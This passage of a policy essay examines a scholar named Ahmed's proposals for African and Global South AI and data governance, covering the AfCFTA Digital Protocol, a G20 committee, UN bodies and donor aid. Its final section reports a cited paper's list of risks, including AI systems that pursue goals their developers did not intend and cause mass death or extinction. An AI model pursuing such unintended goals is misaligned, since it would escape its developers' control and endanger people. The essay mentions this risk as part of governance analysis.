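Ahmed prefers the Protocol because it could create binding conditions that let all SACU members benefit from the framework. She therefore wants the Protocol to help carry out the framework's guidance, and others have taken a similar view. The African Union has published guidelines for putting data provisions into the Protocol. AfriSIG's *Multistakeholder consultation on implementing the African Continental Free Trade Area* (2024) produced recommendations for applying the Protocol in compliance with the framework.

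The commercial argument for binding rules is strong. According to Brookings' *Realizing Africa's digital trade potential under the AfCFTA*, companies must deal with 54 different regulatory environments without the Protocol. In *Cross-border data flows in Africa*, Makumbirofa, Akello and Omar likewise contrast the shared goal of a single digital market with countries' separate rules on data protection and transfers. But in 2022 the African Union cautioned in its data framework that trade agreements alone are not the right instruments for governing cross-border data, because they had not produced universal or interoperable rules elsewhere.

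The Protocol is also far behind the schedule that Ahmed's argument needs. African leaders adopted it in February 2024, while negotiations on eight annexes continued (IISD, *The AfCFTA Digital Protocol*, 2024), and adopted the annexes a year later (Biometric Update, *AU protocol on digital trade expected to boost DPI in Africa*). The Protocol takes effect only after 22 states ratify it. In March 2026, the University of Cape Town's *Trade Talks Africa* reported that ratification was incomplete. It also said that 22 countries had yet to sign, but this may be a confusion with the 22 ratifications required.

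Governments and companies met in Lagos that summer to speed up implementation. The AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action* (2026) presents the meeting as a shift from negotiation to implementation, with deadlines for commitments. But Biometric Update's *African nations recommit to operationalize AfCFTA digital single market framework* reports that the countries there agreed they still had to step up ratification and write the Protocol into national law. Once the Protocol takes effect, states will have five years to align their laws with it. Even if it took effect at the start of 2027, a SACU company might have to wait until 2032 for its full benefit.

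An earlier treaty, the convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection, gives further reason for caution. The African Union adopted it in 2014, but it took effect only in 2023, and Brookings counts just 15 ratifications. Namibia had ratified it but still had no general data protection act in 2024. A treaty can oblige a government to pass a law, but the government still needs money, staff and votes in parliament to do so.

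The best argument for flexible guidance is that African Union members differ in economic, technical and digital capacity. The African Union acknowledges this in the framework and expects members to meet the more demanding recommendations gradually. South Africa can afford a regulator that Lesotho or Eswatini would struggle to pay for. If all five SACU states had to meet the same standard at once, the smaller ones might sign and fail to comply, or stay out. Guidance lets them start with what they can manage, although it also lets a government do nothing.

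The Protocol also allows for these differences. Besides the transition period, it provides for technical assistance, and states need only "endeavour" to establish data protection authorities and build their capacity. That makes ratification easier, but it leaves the Protocol dependent on the same national authorities whose weakness led Ahmed to prefer binding rules. SACU's members could start sooner by agreeing among themselves on what counts as adequate protection and sharing the cost of enforcing it. This would require the consent of five governments instead of 22 ratifications, and the agreement could later serve as a step towards the Protocol.

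## Proposals to reform global AI governance

Even if African states agreed on binding data rules, most of the companies that build advanced AI, and the governments best placed to regulate them, would still be outside the continent. Ahmed addressed this problem in a June 2023 T20 brief, *Why the G20 Should Lead Multilateral Reform for Inclusive Responsible AI Governance*. She wrote it with Dio Herdiawan Tobing of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks large companies on their contribution to development, and Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. They proposed a G20 committee that would give poorer countries a role in writing AI rules.

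### A committee for AI and data

Ahmed and colleagues argue that China, the European Union and the United States, which they call the "AI Big Three", shape the rules for AI to suit themselves. Each tries to spread its technical standards and values abroad, which leaves poorer countries with a patchwork of rules that ignores their needs. Experts from the Global South have little influence in the existing forums, whose decisions are rarely binding. The three authors expect the gains from AI to go mainly to countries that already have investors and good infrastructure, while countries that depend on labour and natural resources fall further behind.

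They give little evidence that the Global South has weak influence, such as a count of seats or votes by region. Their overview of existing forums is a table of nine institutions and groups, credited only to "Various sources". The UN's advisory body on AI provided better evidence a year later. It examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

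Ahmed and colleagues credit the idea of a G20 coordinating committee to a 2021 paper by Thorsten Jelinek, Wendell Wallach and Danil Kerimi. In the 2023 version, the committee would cover data as well as AI and coordinate policy across sectors. The African Union Commission, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the South American trade bloc Mercosur would have seats, and countries outside the G20 would take part from the start, including in drafting technical standards.

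A Global South Working Group within the committee would provide technical assistance, scholarships and money for joint research. A Global AI Knowledge Hub would collect research and policy advice and involve citizens as well as experts in turning ethical concerns into rules. The committee would also arrange technology transfers and help pay for the digital infrastructure that poorer countries need to meet agreed standards.

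Ahmed and colleagues call the principle behind this design a "decolonial-informed approach", which means making policy with attention to colonial imbalances of power and to the knowledge of the people those imbalances exclude. For example, if the committee were drafting a standard for testing AI credit models, members from rich countries might assume that lenders have long credit histories for most applicants. A Nigerian member could point out that most women in Nigeria had no bank account when Ahmed studied fintech there, and ask for a test that works with sparse records.

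The proposal does not specify how the committee would make decisions, who would fund it, or what would happen if the working group disagreed with a large member. A working group without a vote could give good advice and be ignored, which is the proposal's own criticism of existing forums.

### Whether the G20 could make it work

The paper's table lists the G20's weakness as a "limited ability to enforce policies across member states". It lists much the same weakness for the UN, but also "global reach and legitimacy" as a strength. The G20's advantage is that it brings together the major economies, including all of the Big Three. However, it works by consensus, so any of the three could block a rule it disliked.

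Ahmed and colleagues answer this in a footnote with two examples of successful G20 cooperation. G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The G20/OECD project on base erosion and profit shifting tries to stop multinational companies from moving profits to low-tax countries. Neither can impose laws, so they rely on governments to adopt agreed standards and review one another's progress.

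These examples show that a forum without legal powers can change national rules, but these forums had advantages that an AI committee would lack. They could work through existing central banks and tax authorities, which had staff and legal powers, whereas many countries have no regulator with real expertise in AI. Governments also had a strong interest in cooperating. Under the global minimum tax that grew out of the tax project, if one country taxes a company below the minimum, another can collect the difference, so a country gains little by staying out. A country with lax AI rules, by contrast, might attract companies that want to avoid stricter rules elsewhere.

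The tax project is also a poor model for giving Southern countries influence. The G20 and OECD countries agreed on the main measures in 2015 and opened the project to all other countries only in 2016. Kenya and Nigeria declined to join its 2021 agreement on taxing multinationals, and African governments later led a push to negotiate a tax convention at the UN instead. Ahmed and colleagues would avoid part of this problem by involving Southern countries from the beginning, but would still have to persuade the largest members to share control of the agenda.

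### What the G20 and the UN have created since

Several newer bodies and decisions resemble parts of the proposal, though there is no evidence that the brief led to them. The African Union gained a seat in the whole G20 in September 2023. AI also moved up the G20's agenda, according to Policy Innovation Lab's *The Evolution of the G20 Digital Agenda* (2026), a study from Stellenbosch University and its partners. As G20 president in 2022, Indonesia treated AI as one of several emerging technologies. India made it a priority in 2023, and Brazil treated it as a question of global equity in 2024.

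South Africa came closest to creating the proposed committee in 2025, when it set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation during its G20 presidency. The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), from the task force's September meeting in Cape Town, describes data governance as a foundation for fair AI, a position Ahmed has long held. Research ICT Africa, her former employer, helped write an annex on the subject. The meeting also acknowledged an AI for Africa Initiative, meant to improve access to computing power, training and representative data, and welcomed a UNESCO facility that helps governments write AI policy.

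These steps are modest compared with the 2023 design. The AI for Africa Initiative is voluntary, depends on voluntary contributions and has no stated budget. A single presidency created the task force, and the next host had different priorities.

The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026) reports that it planned to press members at a September meeting of technology ministers not to create new institutions for governing AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The ministers agreed on a statement and the "Carolina Principles", which call for investment in basic research, help in bringing inventions to market and the adoption of trusted technology, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*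 (2026).

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that countries adopting the principles would not have to harmonise their laws or standardise their regulators, as Gökkoyun (2026) reported in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*. At the same meeting, China supported the UN as the main channel for AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). The kind of G20 committee Ahmed wanted would need both governments' consent.

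The host can also decide who comes. The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reports that the US left South Africa, a founding member, off its list for the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. According to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026), the South African ambassador in Washington said in October that his government had moved on and was already talking to the United Kingdom, the next host. This is a serious problem for the 2023 proposal, because a host that can keep a full member out of the summit could even more easily exclude a working group of countries outside the G20.

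In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of a permanent body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity and assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel partly resembles the Knowledge Hub, but it has no mandate to write rules.

The UN also launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all its member states, and scheduled the first session for July 2026 in Geneva. In a May 2026 policy brief, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, welcomed both bodies but warned that travel and visa problems could stop people from poorer countries attending meetings in Geneva and New York. It wants the third session to take place in the Global South. In February, India had shown that this was practical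 by hosting an AI summit with delegations from more than a hundred countries and international organisations. By March, 92 countries had signed the summit's declaration, which calls for wider access to AI resources.

The UN bodies offer the broad membership that Ahmed wanted, but they do not solve the problem of enforcement and they leave much to national governments. Tombe (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, argues that global governance alone is not enough for Africa and that African countries need stronger national and regional responses. Ahmed's concern about weak data protection authorities supports this argument.

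### The "white saviour industrial complex"

Ahmed took a much sharper tone in *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance*, which she published with the European University Institute in August 2024. The writer Teju Cole coined the phrase "white saviour industrial complex" in 2012 to criticise Western charity that makes the giver feel good without addressing the causes of suffering. Ahmed applies it to the people and institutions that write AI rules for others.

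Ahmed writes that most designers of AI systems come from the Global North, and that their values influence which data and decisions a system favours. Western countries also treat their AI rules as "golden standards" and export them to places with different institutions and priorities. She argues that these copied rules often work badly, and that countries rely on foreign experts to apply them. This leaves less room for local expertise, so the countries remain dependent.

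In the essay, Ahmed also writes that members of a privileged minority in South Africa, by which she appears to mean mainly white South Africans, present themselves abroad as the voices of African people. She says donors fund them because they are easy to work with, and that token relationships with Indigenous subordinates make them look representative. She argues that, as beneficiaries of apartheid, they have little reason to challenge the system that supports them.

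Ahmed proposes five remedies. People from the Global Majority should be included in global discussions and receive funding to take part. Governments and developers should work with local experts to adapt AI to local law, culture and economic conditions. Funders should support partnerships in which communities help design policy from the start. AI ethics should accommodate several moral traditions, an approach Ahmed calls ethical pluralism. Researchers should "decolonise" their work by examining their own position, valuing Indigenous knowledge and supporting local research.

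### What the essay documents and what it asserts

The claim about designers' values has the best support, mostly from other work. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of the cultural values in OpenAI's language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than the earlier GPT-3, and the researchers attributed such differences to training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. A developer's choice of training method can therefore change the values a system expresses, even if nobody intended it.

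There is also evidence that EU rules influence other countries' policies. Pollicy (2025) describes the EU as the main setter of digital standards and cites its influence as one reason African countries' AI strategies resemble one another. This is an example of the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules become the norm elsewhere. Ahmed writes that EU rules "may not be suitable" for other countries and that Western privacy laws may overlook local attitudes, but she gives no example of a copied rule that harmed a country.

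Harm from copying foreign laws would be difficult to prove. If a country copies the EU's data protection law and companies ignore it, the law may be a bad fit, or the regulator may have no money to enforce it. Without that money, a law written at home would fail too. A fair test would compare compliance costs and the number of complaints regulators resolved in countries with similar budgets, some of which copied a law and some of which wrote their own.

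Mudeyi and Effoduh (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, support Ahmed's conclusion about dependence. They belong to a school of legal thought that studies how international law has served powerful states, and they warn that without a decolonial approach the Global South risks becoming more dependent on foreign technology. Their argument is largely theoretical, so it supports her reasoning but does not provide the missing cases.

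Criticism of exported rules can also lead to very different policies. Bhatti (2026), in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, argues that EU digital rules hold back innovation, which might persuade a government to regulate less. Ahmed instead wants countries to write their own rules and have a say in shared ones. The US campaign against new AI institutions would move them further from having that say.

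Ahmed's charge about who speaks for South Africa abroad is the least documented part of the essay. She names no person, organisation or meeting. She quotes the World Bank on how the country's history of exclusion has left many people cut off from the digital economy, which supports her account of inequality but is not evidence of who represents the country. Researchers could investigate that by recording who represents South Africa at international AI meetings, who pays for them and whom they consult.

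The same questions would apply to Ahmed. She published the essay through a European institution where she had just been a fellow, and she led an advisory group for an EU platform. That does not make her wrong, and she may know the problem well from this work. But a speaker's background cannot by itself show that she represents a community. Her remedies would be stronger if they gave communities a way to choose their representatives or hold them to account.

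### Changing how aid works

Much of this argument is about funding, since donors decide which projects and spokespeople to support. In her Partnership on AI interview, Ahmed called for an end to "tied aid", which a country must spend on goods or services from the donor. If a donor pays for a government's cloud storage on condition that it uses the donor's companies, local firms lose the contract and switching later may be expensive for the government. Ahmed also blames donor-driven aid for creating oligopolies, markets that a few companies control.

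Ahmed wants donors to replace short programmes with long-term investment in infrastructure, education and government institutions, planned with local people. This would suit AI well, because a two-year project can train officials but cannot build a power grid or a university department. However, long-term funding does not remove dependence on donors. A ministry that relies on one donor for ten years may be more exposed than one with several short grants, unless the plan sets a date for local revenue to take over.

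Ahmed does not name a donor or programme that already works as she would like. Her ideas could be tried in the $3 billion Global Fund for AI that the UN Secretary-General called for in February 2026, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. If governments create the fund, its rules on purchasing and board membership will matter as much as its size.

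### Existential risk and highly capable AI

The T20 brief twice mentions "existential" risks from AI, a term for threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Ahmed and her co-authors do not explain what these risks are, and none of their recommendations deals with them specifically. They focus mainly on how power and money are distributed.

In a December 2024 paper published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues argue that governments in the Global South should pay direct attention to the most advanced AI systems. They define "highly capable AI" as AI that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They expected it within five to ten years, and AI has since moved much closer to that description.

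They describe six risks, each tied to a weakness that many Southern countries share:

1. Companies in rich countries could automate work that they now send abroad, such as telemarketing and IT services. Countries that compete on cheap labour would lose export income.
2. Autonomous weapons could make armed conflict more frequent and deadly. Groups that cannot build such weapons might get them from foreign governments or smugglers.
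3. Governments could use AI to watch and silence opponents in countries where courts and privacy laws are too weak to stop them.
4. AI could manipulate people more effectively where trust in technology is high and education levels are low.
5. Systems built on Western data and judgements could push other cultures aside.
6. Systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend could cause mass death, or even human extinction.

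The fifth risk is close to Ahmed's argument about designers' values, and the first resembles the T20 brief's warning about countries that rely on labour. The sixth is different because a fairer distribution of AI's benefits would do nothing by itself to prevent it. Some of the evidence is indirect. On manipulation, for example, Abungu and colleagues rely partly on research linking education to belief in misinformation and assume that people would respond to persuasive AI in a similar way.

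Abungu and colleagues' strongest argument is that domestic rules might come too late to stop a dangerous AI service. A government can try to block the service, but people can get around the block with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run the service may be in another country. They warn that being "concerned about AI in a general way will not suffice", and want Southern governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and form coalitions to put pressure on leading companies and Western governments while the technology is still under development.

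That warning applies to the T20 brief, but the two proposals could work together. A Global South Working Group could have been a place to form such a coalition, and a country with no say in AI rules has little chance of influencing how catastrophic risks are handled. Neither proposal explains what would make powerful companies or governments listen. Control over critical minerals or access to large markets might give Southern states some leverage if they could agree to use it together.

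Before the paper came out, Abungu, Malonza and Adan had already considered the role of countries in the Global South in governing catastrophic AI risk, in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023). The Global Center on AI Governance, which also runs an African observatory on responsible AI, has since set up an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. The proposed themes for the UN's Global Dialogue include both safe AI and the gap in access between rich and poor countries.
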